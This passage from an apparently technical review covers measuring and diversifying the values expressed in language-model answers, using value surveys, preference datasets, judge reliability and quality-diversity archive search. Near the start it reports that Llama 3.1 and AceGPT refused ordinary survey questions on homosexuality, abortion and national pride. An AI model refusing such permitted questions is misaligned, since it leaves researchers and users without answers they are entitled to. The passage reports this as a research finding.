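where *σ*_seed is the standard deviation of the repeated answers, *σ*_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions, and *σ*_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the typical difference between models.

All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, including four from Chinese developers. But the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved another model by only 0.1. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national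 pride.

The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, measures the spread between models and includes no countries. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. The shifts on the map are therefore better evidence than the ratio that a model's cultural position is uncertain. All the questions were in English, and nine of the models had at most eight billion parameters. Larger models may be steadier, although GPT-4o was among the noisier ones.

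A model's answers to a values survey are therefore a poor basis for choosing a country's bins. Requesting a forceful tone in a search may also change the values in the answer, since combative instructions moved the models towards secular-rational values on average.

### Asking members of a community

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their data set, Re3Culture, appeared in October 2026. They screened participants for long experience of the community, using indicators such as language, residence and family background, and sought variety in age, gender, region and ethnicity. They kept each person's judgments separate, so disagreement within a community stays visible.

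Each participant chose questions that they considered important, realistic and distinctive for their culture. For every question they did the following:

1. They selected the relevant values from a list and added any that were missing.
2. They ranked these values by importance.
3. They wrote an answer guided by the ranking.
4. They listed responses that would be inappropriate.

Participants did this from their own point of view and, separately, from what they took to be their community's.

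On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average distance between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between four Asian cultures. This seems to conflict with Inglehart and Welzel's claim that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them, but the studies used different questions, and the four cultures are more alike than countries worldwide. The internal differences are large enough that an archive for one of these communities needs separate bins for them.

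People's questionnaire scores barely predicted which values they ranked higher on a particular question. The scores put pairs of values in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction on law and rights (0.201 to 0.153), but self-direction was far ahead on personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). A developer should therefore ask people which values bear on the specific question, such as compulsory voting.

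The written answers support a separate axis for values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. An answer may not show how its writer ranks those values, however. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the values their writers had chosen, but found the exact ranking reflected in only 34.9%.

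Re3Culture can't fully address the criticism that existing lists are incomplete. A language model filtered the questions before participants saw them, keeping only those that touched on Schwartz's theory or another established framework. This step could have removed concerns outside all of these frameworks, although participants could still add them when answering the remaining questions.

### Three ways to cover several cultures

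Suppose a developer wants archives on compulsory voting for several countries, each with five stances, three tones and a budget of 2,000 attempts. The developer could use the same broad values for every country, choose separate values for each, or divide the broad values into local ones.

| Design | Value bins | Cells | Attempts per cell | Value comparisons across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
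| Schwartz's four groups everywhere | 4 | 60 | 33 | all cells |
| Four values chosen in each country | 4 | 60 | 33 | only values that countries share |
| Four groups, with one split into three local values | 6 | 90 | 22 | all cells, after merging |

Using the same four groups in every country makes comparison easy. The developer could see, for example, that one country's archive has no argument against compulsory voting that appeals to openness to change. But the argument about duty to parents who fought for the vote would probably go in the conservation group, along with an argument that citizens must obey the law.

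Letting each team choose its own values avoids this. A South Korean team might choose filial duty, harmony, fairness and freedom, and a South African team might choose ubuntu, equality, dignity and freedom. If both archives fill 80% of their cells, readers can learn little from those figures about which archive covers more of the debate. The teams can compare stance and tone, but the only values they can compare are in the 15 freedom cells, and only if both teams define freedom in the same way.

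If local values were nested within shared groups, the South Korean team could divide conservation into filial duty, harmony and obedience to the law. To compare countries, it would merge these three bins and keep the best answer for each stance and tone, which would restore the common 60 cells. The full archive would still hold the arguments left out of the merged version.

This design needs a rule for assigning each local value to a group. Honour could count as status, which belongs to self-enhancement, or as a traditional code, which belongs to conservation. If honour goes in different groups in two countries, their merged grids no longer match. The split also raises conservation's share of the cells from a quarter to a half, so a developer who trains a model on every elite should give the conservation answers less weight.

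Locally chosen values are enough for a single country. When comparisons between countries matter, local values inside shared groups seem the best of the three options, because a developer can merge fine categories later but can't recover answers that coarse ones discarded. Community members know which local values to add, and a developer could ask them to rank the reasons behind their own answers, as Yao and colleagues did.

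## What people choose and what deployed models offer

Surveys of values record what people say is important to them, but someone who rates religion highly may still want a secular answer to a practical question. Zhang and colleagues (July 2025, revised February 2026) had people choose between answers and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. The study also produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers.

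### How the survey worked

The researchers began with a pilot study of about 200 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their four candidate dimensions were views on gender roles, individualism versus collectivism, and the two dimensions of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Participants judged ten prepared sets of answers and wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. When the researchers sorted the written answers by the values in them, the two map dimensions stood out, so 70% of the prompts in the main survey tested those two.

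The main survey went as follows:

1. The researchers collected 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom".
2. For each prompt, they had a Llama model write short answers that varied along one dimension, and picked three by hand, usually one at each pole and one balanced.
3. They added a default answer, which the same model wrote without any instruction about values.
4. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults per country. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of the four answers to each.
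5. On the first dimension, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. On the second, self-expression scored 1 and survival 0. Each person's position was the average of their scores.

One prompt was "I'm very tired. Can I skip my exercise today?" The traditional answer was to push through, the secular-rational one was to rest, and the balanced one was to do a shorter workout. These differences are much milder than those in the World Values Survey's questions about God and abortion.

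In every country, the scores clustered around the balanced point, with many people in each quadrant of the map. The countries looked alike, although Inglehart and Welzel derived the dimensions from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were not political. If so, we can't infer much from the results about how people would divide over compulsory voting.

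The spread of scores also exaggerates how much people differ, because each score rests on few choices. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person saw about seven for each. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so the average American's score on each dimension rests on about three choices. People who chose among the other three answers at random would also cluster around the balanced point and appear in every quadrant. A developer who runs a similar survey should check whether people's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

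### The default answers of 21 models

The models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced answer from the survey and picked the one closer to a given pole. It compared every pair in both orders. It matched the researchers' hand labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues counted a person's preferences as matching the models' if they scored at or above the lowest model score on each dimension, and 41% did. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average.

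The 41% figure is good evidence of where the models stand but weaker evidence of how people differ. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint and everyone had chosen at random, with three choices per dimension, about 40% of people would still have been at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. Real choices were surely not all random, but the figure alone can't show that.

The researchers may also have made the models look more one-sided by usually matching prompts to a dimension on which the default Llama answer already took a side. But that doesn't explain why models from several companies leaned the same way. Zhang and colleagues also cite Jiang and others, who collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

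Making word choice more random did not reliably make the models' values more varied. Several models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The 21 models date from early 2025 or before, so a developer should repeat the audit with the model that will write the archive, in the archive readers' language.

### Asking one model for diverse values

Traditional answers became far more common when Zhang and colleagues asked for four diverse responses in a single request instead of sampling responses independently, even though the request named neither dimension. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The table gives the share of four-answer sets that contained at least one answer with the rarer value, averaged over the models.

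| Value | Four independent samples | One request for diverse values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

We can estimate from this how rare the traditional answers were. If each independent sample is traditional with probability *p*, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this to 0.15 gives a *p* of about 4%. At that rate, matching the 60% from a single request would take about 23 independent samples. The true number is probably higher, because some prompts produce traditional answers much more often than others.

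At that rate, a search with 2,000 attempts would produce about 80 traditional answers, so a single bin for traditional answers would not stay empty. But with five stances and three tones, those 80 answers would be spread across 15 cells, or about five per cell. Requesting particular kinds of answer is therefore most useful when a rare value has to be combined with other axes.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn preferences from these sets. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and prepared three versions of the candidate answers. One had independent samples from a single model, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had the diverse sets from a single model. The judge simulated a person who always prefers one value and marked the best answer in each set. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices, using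 four methods. The table covers the larger model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, where 50% means no change.

| Preferred value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, diverse request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
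| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. Pooling 21 models helped little, because their answers leaned the same way. Training with the diverse sets also helped with the values that the models already expressed by default, since a preference for secular answers is hard to learn when all the candidates are equally secular. The same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models, so the experiment shows that models could learn the judge's preferences, but not whether people would notice or like the change.

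A developer can get much more variety for an archive from a general request for diverse answers, without naming an axis. However, 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. A general request doesn't specify how the answers should differ, so that depends on the model. For example, GPT-4o's four diverse answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" differed mainly over whether to take a break or start on the task. The experiment didn't compare the general request with one that names the dimensions, so it doesn't show how much naming them would add.

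Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions do not capture every way people's preferences differ. They consider the failure of independent sampling their stronger result, because a method that misses two such broad dimensions is clearly inadequate. The diverse request's success on both dimensions is weaker evidence that it works, because it might miss others.

The Community Alignment dataset could help a developer find other dimensions. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Participants explained 44% of their choices, and a developer could read these explanations to see which differences people mention. But the instructions for generating the shared prompts excluded politics, so contested questions come up mainly in prompts that participants wrote themselves.

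### Matching a group while losing its variety

A model can get closer to the people it is supposed to represent and still give the same answer for almost all of them. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) showed this in a training experiment on six small open models. The models played survey respondents from 14 countries, such as a female teacher in China, and answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey. An alignment score measured how close their answers were to those of real people with the same profile, and a diversity score measured how much the answers differed between respondents from different countries.

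Real people scored 37.9 on diversity, and the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on real people's answers, alignment improved in every model, by as much as 11.9 points, but diversity fell to between 0.5 and 10.6.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose 60% of a group say yes to a question and 40% say no, and their profiles don't show who says which. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them, while one that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's variety but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Scoring by matches therefore favours the model with no variety.

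This can't explain every case. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. They did so even though the researchers had made sure the training data contained varied answers.

The experiment shows why an audit should compare the spread of answers as well as their average. If the public splits evenly over compulsory voting, a model that writes a balanced answer every time matches the public's average but never takes a position that either side holds. The experiment used one training method and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much variety deployed chatbots have lost.

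### What users bring to chatbots

In these studies, researchers chose the questions. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, looked at what users brought up themselves in 4.30 million public conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Language models labelled the users' messages, and their labels for whether a message was political matched human labels 85% of the time.

Only 3.9% of the conversations were political. The share was 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share by link, so it depends heavily on the source, and none of the collections is a random sample of users. The political messages had these purposes:

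| Purpose | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Seeking information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or drafting | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or otherwise processing a document | 11.8% |
| Stating an opinion or arguing | 9.4% |
| Other | about 1% |

Most users therefore don't reveal a position, and a developer can't tell from their prompts which values they want in an answer. Someone who asks how compulsory voting works in Australia may not need a persuasive essay from either side. An archive of arguments suits people who want to debate the question or write about it. For those who want information, the amount of detail might be a more useful axis than tone.

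The minority who took positions offer some evidence about which axes to keep separate. Their economic and social positions correlated at only 0.21 to 0.36, which fits the surveys' finding that one left–right scale summarises opinions poorly. The extremity of a position and the emotional intensity of the message correlated at 0.19 to 0.23. Labelling errors lower these figures, since two models' scores for the same messages correlated at only 0.71 to 0.75. A rough correction raises the highest figures to about 0.5 for economic and social positions, and 0.3 for extremity and emotion. The weak correlation between extremity and emotion supports separate axes for stance and tone, because people can hold an extreme position calmly or a moderate one angrily.

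How users express themselves also changes with events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of American political conversations that took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Zu found no clear change in either share outside the United States. An audit in a quiet month could therefore underestimate how many people want a forceful answer.

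### A rule for choosing axes, and where it fails

The comparison of people with models suggests that an axis is worth adding if people's choices differ along it but the model's default answers do not. In that case, some people want answers that ordinary sampling won't supply. The table applies this rule to three possible axes for the voting question, using invented figures.

| Axis | People's choices | Default answers | What the rule recommends |
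|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or equality | 45% and 55% | 5% and 95% | add |
| For or against | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | leave out |
| British or American spelling | 40% and 60% | 0% and 100% | add |

The first recommendation is sensible, but the other two are mistakes. An archive that leaves out stance because the default answers already vary would lose that variety, since answers for and against would compete for the same cells. A dataset of samples doesn't have this problem because it keeps every sample. For an archive, then, the main reason to add an axis is that people disagree, whether or not the defaults vary. Uniform defaults mainly indicate which bins will need extra requests.

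The spelling axis satisfies both parts of the rule, but it adds no arguments, and a program could convert the spelling afterwards. The rule must therefore also require that readers would lose something of substance if the search kept only one of the two answers.

The measure of what people want also depends on the options they see. In the survey, people chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If they had been indifferent between the four answers, the figure would have been 25%. But the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two answers on that side and one on the other. The default may also have been more helpful for reasons unrelated to values. The figures therefore don't necessarily mean that many people are content with what models already write.

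When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. A fairer test of an axis would offer one answer per bin, all of similar length and quality.

### Missing answers and avoided answers

Counting default answers can't show why a kind of answer is rare. The model may be unable to write it well, may have learned from raters to write something else, or may be following its developer's policy. Suppose a fifth of readers favour an argument against compulsory voting that rests on a false claim about election fraud, and the model never makes it. The figures would look the same as for a neglected but reasonable argument from duty, so both would get a bin under the rule.

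Asking for the answer directly helps to narrow down the cause. If the model then writes a good argument from duty, it was able to do so and used other arguments by default. The diverse requests showed this ability for traditional answers in 60% of the sets. The remaining 40% are harder to interpret, because each set held only four answers and some of the 60 prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", leave little room for traditional values.

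A refusal suggests that training discouraged the answer, but not that anyone intended this. Comparing a model before and after training doesn't establish intent either. In Zhang, Xu and Zhang's experiment, many answers disappeared during fine-tuning although the researchers had tried to keep the training data varied. Evidence that an omission was deliberate would have to come from the developer's written rules or its instructions to raters. The makers of an archive may disagree with even a deliberate omission, so they still have to decide whether the answer is reasonable enough to deserve a cell.

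## How reliably answers can be placed on the axes

Once an archive's makers have decided which kinds of answer should get a cell, the judge has to recognise them. Researchers test a judge by having people label the same texts and comparing the results. The simplest measure is the share of texts that the judge and the people label the same way. Two labellers sometimes agree by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

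### Stance

*Framing the Narrative* reports such a test on 200 answers that language models wrote about ten political topics. Three people and three language models rated each answer's stance on a five-point scale. The last row of the table covers a larger set of answers that people did not rate.

| Who is compared | Same rating | At most one point apart | Same side of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
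| Median of the people and median of the judges | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Pairs of people | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| Pairs of judges | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |
| Pairs of judges, on answers by closed models | 36–48% | 70–79% | 40–58% |

The judges were at least as consistent as people on the 200 answers, all from open-weight models (which anyone can download). They agreed far less about answers by three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a developer who writes the archive with a closed model can't rely on the 64% figure and should run a new check.

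In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models placed 6,858 quotations from cognitive science on a seven-band scale of realism. Pairs of models chose the same band 78.4% of the time and were within one band of each other 88.4% of the time. They did worst in the middle bands, where authors hedge. Some earlier tests avoided this difficulty. The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) allowed only "favour" or "against", which left no label for a balanced answer.

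### Values

The best-known tests of value detection are the Touché ValueEval tasks, in which research teams compete to find Schwartz's values in texts. The 2023 task used written arguments. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the annotators all had a Western background and chose one to five values per argument. The 2024 data set has about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled with the 19 narrower values.

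Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested several models on the 2024 data. They measured F1, which is 1 if a model flags every text that expresses a value and no others, and averaged it over the 19 values. The best classifier trained on the task scored 0.31 when its input included notes on how to tell similar values apart. Language models without such training scored at most 0.24 with these notes and at most 0.22 with only definitions of the values in the prompt. No model reached 0.18 for humility, freedom of thought or not upsetting others.

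An archive's judge could probably do better, because it reads a whole answer. Yeste and Rosso's models were given single sentences from news articles, about half of which express no value. Yeste and Rosso also used open language models from 2024 and early 2025, and they describe their scores as a lower bound.

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments from Chinese competitive debates, which are closer to an archive's material, and labels them with only the ten original values. Its program reads a speaker's claim, one supporting reason and, where available, similar examples labelled by people. The program reached an F1 of 0.82, while GPT-4o reached 0.64 when asked directly. The gap suggests that a judge needs more than a list of definitions.

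Agreement on text written by models varies widely. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people labelled the values in 240 such texts and agreed closely (kappa 0.81). In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people and a judge rated how strongly responses emphasised particular values, and their 3,060 pairs of ratings correlated at only 0.48. A classifier had marked half of the values as irrelevant to the situation, which should have made agreement easier.

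Reliability also depends on which model is the judge. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared two models with two human annotators on 40 conversations between AI agents. Gemini-3-Flash agreed moderately with the annotators (alpha 0.41), while GPT-5.2 hardly agreed with them at all (0.10).

### Moral foundations

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. At least three of them read each tweet and marked which of the five original foundations it upheld or violated. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that agreement was low to moderate, and lowest on authority, loyalty and purity. Annotators who labelled images for *MoralCLIP* (2025) reached alphas of 0.18 to 0.42, which the paper describes as in line with earlier efforts, including the Twitter corpus.

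Ren and colleagues trained a standard classifier to predict each annotator's labels, and it reached an average F1 of 0.63. A version that also learned each annotator's habits reached 0.73. These scores show that much of the disagreement is predictable, and so isn't carelessness. But the tweets are short and the classifier is an old type, so the scores aren't a guide to how well a current judge would label a full answer.

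Some texts may get no label because a content filter rejects them. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), a commercial filter rejected about 10% of the tweets for abusive or sexual language. A similar filter in an archive would probably reject forceful answers more often than measured ones.

### Rating how strongly an answer expresses a value

A judge can also score the intensity of each value, from −10 (strongly opposes it) to 10 (strongly supports it). When Kim and colleagues asked several models for such a number directly, the models disagreed about the sign for 48% of the texts. Their system, VALUEFLOW, asks for comparisons instead:

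1. For each value, the researchers collect up to 10,000 texts. Language models compare them in pairs and say which supports the value more.
2. A statistical model gives each text *i* a score *θᵢ* that best explains the comparisons. The probability that text *a* beats text *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(*θ_b* − *θ_a*)).
3. The program rescales the scores to run from −10 to 10. The scored texts then serve as anchors.
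4. To score a new answer, a judge ranks it among five anchors spread along the scale, and repeats this three times with different anchors.
5. The program finds the score that makes these rankings most probable.

An answer that usually ranks above an anchor at 2 and below one at 6 gets a score between 2 and 6. With rankings, disagreement about the sign of the score fell to 29%. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores that different models gave the same text fell from 7.1 points to 2.8.

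An intensity score keeps information that a single label discards. This matters because model-written arguments often mix values. Li and colleagues measured how widely each debate turn spread its appeals across values. If their entropy figures use natural logarithms, turns by people were as spread out as if they appealed equally to 3.5 values, and turns by models as if they appealed equally to 4.3 to 4.7. Judges from university debate teams also preferred the human debates for focus in 74% of comparisons.

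The scores don't show which value is dominant, however, because Kim and colleagues calibrate each value's scale separately. An answer with 6 for equality and 5 for duty doesn't necessarily rest more on equality. Scoring 2,000 answers on seven values also takes 42,000 rankings, while giving each answer one label takes 2,000 calls. Scoring only the 60 elites of a finished archive takes 1,260 rankings. To find the dominant value, it is better to ask the judge which value the argument would fail without.

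### Errors on several axes add up

An answer is placed in the right cell only if the judge is right on every axis. If errors on the axes are independent, the probability of this is the product of the accuracies. With 80% accuracy on each of three axes, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the judge would place about 51% of answers in the right cell.

| Accuracy on each axis | Right cell, two axes | Right cell, three axes |
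|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% |

If errors on three axes are independent, placing 90% of answers correctly on all three requires about 96.5% accuracy on each. But the errors may not be independent. With 80% accuracy per axis, 80% of answers would be in the right cell if the judge's errors all fell on the same confusing answers, but only 40% would be if no answer had more than one error.

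Yeste and Rosso's results show how small changes add up. Giving a classifier the whole document instead of one sentence changed 4.3% of its decisions about whether a value was present. Because each sentence needs 19 such decisions, 52.8% of sentences ended up with a different set of values. If the changes had been independent, 57% of sentences would have been affected.

### How many bins a judge can tell apart

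On an ordered axis such as stance or warmth, most errors put an answer in a neighbouring bin. Suppose answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, which *b* equal bins divide, and the judge's scores are off by *a* on average. An answer changes bins if it lies closer to a boundary than the error in that direction. There are *b* − 1 boundaries, so as long as errors are smaller than a bin,

share of answers in the wrong bin ≈ (*b* − 1) × *a*

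Kim and colleagues' anchor scores differed from people's ratings by an average of 1.4 points on a 20-point scale, so *a* = 0.07. The formula then predicts that 14% of answers would land in the wrong bin with three bins, 28% with five and 42% with seven. With six bins, it predicts that 65% would land in the right one. In a separate test with six ordered categories, the system matched people exactly 60.8% of the time and was within one category 86.7% of the time.

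With a judge of this quality, a developer who wants at least 80% accuracy on the axis can use only three bins. If there were more, the judge would partly fill them with answers that belong in neighboring bins, which would raise coverage without adding variety.

Boundaries also magnify small differences between judges. *Framing the Narrative* tested whether loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", moved an answer to the other side of neutral. For open-weight models, this happened in about 8% of pairs according to two judges and 20.5% according to the third, although the average shift was similar for all three.

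### Halo: inferring values from stance

A judge may read that an answer opposes compulsory voting and assume that it appeals to liberty, as such answers often do. Psychologists call this spillover from one judgement to another a halo effect. Overall accuracy can hide it. If 90% of the answers against compulsory voting rest on liberty, a judge that labels all of them "liberty" is right 90% of the time. But it always leaves the cell for equality arguments against compulsory voting empty.

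Li and colleagues' program receives the speaker's stance along with each reason. This helps it interpret the reason, but could also lead it to guess the value from the stance. The people who checked its labels also judged claims and reasons together, so their agreement with the program doesn't rule out that the stance biased both in the same way.

Yeste and Rosso describe a similar error with topics. In one sentence, an official conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better, and the classifier correctly labeled it conformity to rules. When the researchers added a note about societal security to the input, the classifier wrongly applied that label too, because the note matched the sentence's topic.

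### Selection: keeping the mistakes

Labelling errors do more damage in an archive than in an ordinary data set, because MAP-Elites stores anything that lands in an empty cell. If only four of 2,000 answers truly belong in a rare cell, a judge that recognises 80% of them puts about three there. If it also misplaces 0.5% of the other answers into this cell, that adds about ten wrong ones. About three quarters of the cell's candidates are therefore wrong, even if the judge is accurate on average.

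Competition for a cell can make this worse, because misplaced answers often come from common kinds that the model writes well, so they may beat the clumsier answers that belong there. If a cell is infeasible, every answer in it is misplaced, but the cell still counts as filled in the coverage figure. A random sample of all 2,000 answers would therefore overstate how accurately the elites are placed.

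### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to label an answer again before storing it. If the errors were independent, requiring two matching labels in the example above would cut the expected number of wrong candidates from ten to 0.05 and still admit two or three of the four right ones. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Rewording the prompt and shuffling the categories helps to expose them. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a reworded prompt changed direct ratings by 3.6 points on average, and several judges favoured a text because it came first or because it came second.

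Several judges can also vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time on each axis. With three axes, that would raise the share of answers placed in the right cell from 51% to 72%. But *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that judges from the same model family agree especially often, so their consensus may only reflect shared habits. The judges should come from different families, and the developer should first compare each judge's labels with human labels.

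People should check the elites in sparse cells without seeing the judge's labels. For a 60-cell archive, they can read every elite. For a larger one, they can check a random sample of sparse cells, but finding no errors in 30 cells would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

To detect a halo, a developer can reverse an answer's stance while keeping its value:

1. Take an answer such as "Yes, because everyone should have equal influence, and the poor vote less."
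2. Rewrite it for the other side, for example "No, because fines would give the poor an unequal burden."
3. Have a person confirm that both versions rest on equality.
4. Have the judge label the value in each version, in separate calls.
5. Compare how often the label changes with how often it changes when the judge reads the same text twice.

If labels change in 10% of repeated readings and 35% of stance reversals, stance probably accounts for much of the difference. Changing the value while keeping the stance the same tests whether the judge notices the argument at all.

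### When people disagree

Human labels are the standard for all of these checks, but annotators disagree with each other, sometimes because the instructions are unclear. In *Framing the Narrative*, one annotator's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, perhaps because that person rated hedged answers as neutral. A written rule for hedged answers would settle most such cases.

Other disagreements arise because annotators read the same text differently. Ren and colleagues could predict these disagreements from an annotator's past labels, so they were not random. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, the two annotators came from different cultures, and Gemini-3-Flash's labels agreed much more with one annotator's (alpha 0.67) than with the other's (0.35). A model judge chosen for its agreement with people may therefore match only some of them.

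A developer can separate noise from different readings by having the same people label an answer again some weeks later. People who change their own labels are probably unsure. If ten people split evenly between loyalty and authority, and repeat their choices later, the answer plausibly belongs in both cells. If their labels are scattered over five values, the answer is unfocused or the definitions are poor. Three annotators are too few to tell these cases apart.

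An answer with two stable readings could compete in both cells, but one text might then fill both and inflate coverage, so the developer would also have to report the number of distinct texts. If the archive is meant to train a model on clearly different arguments, it would be simpler to have the writing model produce two versions, one based on loyalty and one on authority, and keep each only if most readers agree on which value it appeals to.

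## Search experiments with axes written by hand

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* seems to be the first quality-diversity search over written opinions. Herbie Bradley, Andrew Dai and colleagues described an early version in a blog post in May 2023 and published the paper later that year. They wrote all the axes themselves and used a language model to place each text on them.

These experiments used old models. A 13-billion-parameter version of Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, wrote the opinions and stories, and a 70-billion-parameter version trained further to follow instructions judged them. The judge scored 96% on a standard sentiment test but only 58% on a test of logical inference where guessing would score about 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, in versions from March and June 2023, wrote and judged the poems. Current models write and judge far better, so the results are more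 useful for understanding the method than for predicting how good an archive could be now.

### From a judge's answer to an axis

The opinions were about eating vegetables and other plant-based foods. The search started from three hand-written texts, one recommending such foods, one disliking them and one with no opinion. The judge had to answer whether each new text was "positive" or "negative". A language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, and Bradley, Dai and colleagues used these probabilities to place the text on a scale from 0 to 1:

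score = P("positive") / (P("positive") + P("negative"))

If the judge gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This measures the judge's confidence in the label, not how positive the text is. A text that is clearly but only mildly favourable can score 0.97.

The quality score came from a similar yes-or-no question about whether the text was about someone liking vegetables and why. It therefore measured relevance, and a silly opinion could score as highly as a thoughtful one.

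Confident judges score most clear opinions near 0 or 1. With 20 equal bins, a lukewarm recommendation at 0.96 and a glowing one at 0.998 would fall in the same bin, and the archive would keep only one of them. Bradley and colleagues therefore made the bins narrower towards the ends. Their bin from 0.2 to 0.5 is 60 times as wide as the one from 0.995 to 1.

The bins look less lopsided when we convert the scores to log-odds, a scale that stretches out the ends:

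log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

On this scale, the bin from 0.2 to 0.5 is 1.39 units wide, only about twice the width of the bin from 0.99 to 0.995, which is 0.70 units.

Bradley and colleagues compared these uneven bins with equal ones. With equal bins, most opinions landed at the two ends and a bin in the middle stayed empty. The uneven bins led to a significantly higher QD score and spread the opinions more evenly and over a wider range. The most positive elite from the equal bins still described vegetables as a little boring, while the most positive one from the uneven bins expressed a preference for vegetables over meat.

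The same uneven bins made results worse for short stories about a spy and a politician, which the judge scored on a scale from horror to romance. Most stories fell into the wide middle bins, and the horror end had few good ones. Good boundaries therefore depend on how the judge scores the trait. A developer can check this by having the judge score just a few hundred answers before choosing the bins. Comparing QD scores is a weaker check because each score depends on the bins used to calculate it.

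### The search against a fixed prompt

Bradley and colleagues ran each 2,000-iteration search for opinions or stories with five random seeds and compared it with four simpler methods. One prompted the writing model with the same three hand-written examples every time. Another kept the 100 texts with the highest quality scores, regardless of variety. Based on the judge's scores, the quality-diversity search had a significantly higher QD score than each of the four in every task.

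People's ratings were less favourable. Six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, read five texts from one run of each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to one of the two poles or to a neutral category. The human QD score adds up the average ratings for the categories found, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Task | Quality-diversity search | Fixed prompt |
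|---|---|---|
| Opinions on vegetables | 0.617 | 1.000 |
| Stories, horror to romance | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| Stories, tragic to happy ending | 0.933 | 0.650 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.767 |

A margin of 0.005 on so few texts is no evidence that either method is better overall. On opinions, the task closest to an answer archive, the fixed prompt scored much higher and got full marks from both annotators. The measure puts the search at a disadvantage because it has only three categories and gives no credit for filling 20 bins. But that doesn't explain why people also rated the search's opinions lower, at an average of 3.2 compared with 5.0.

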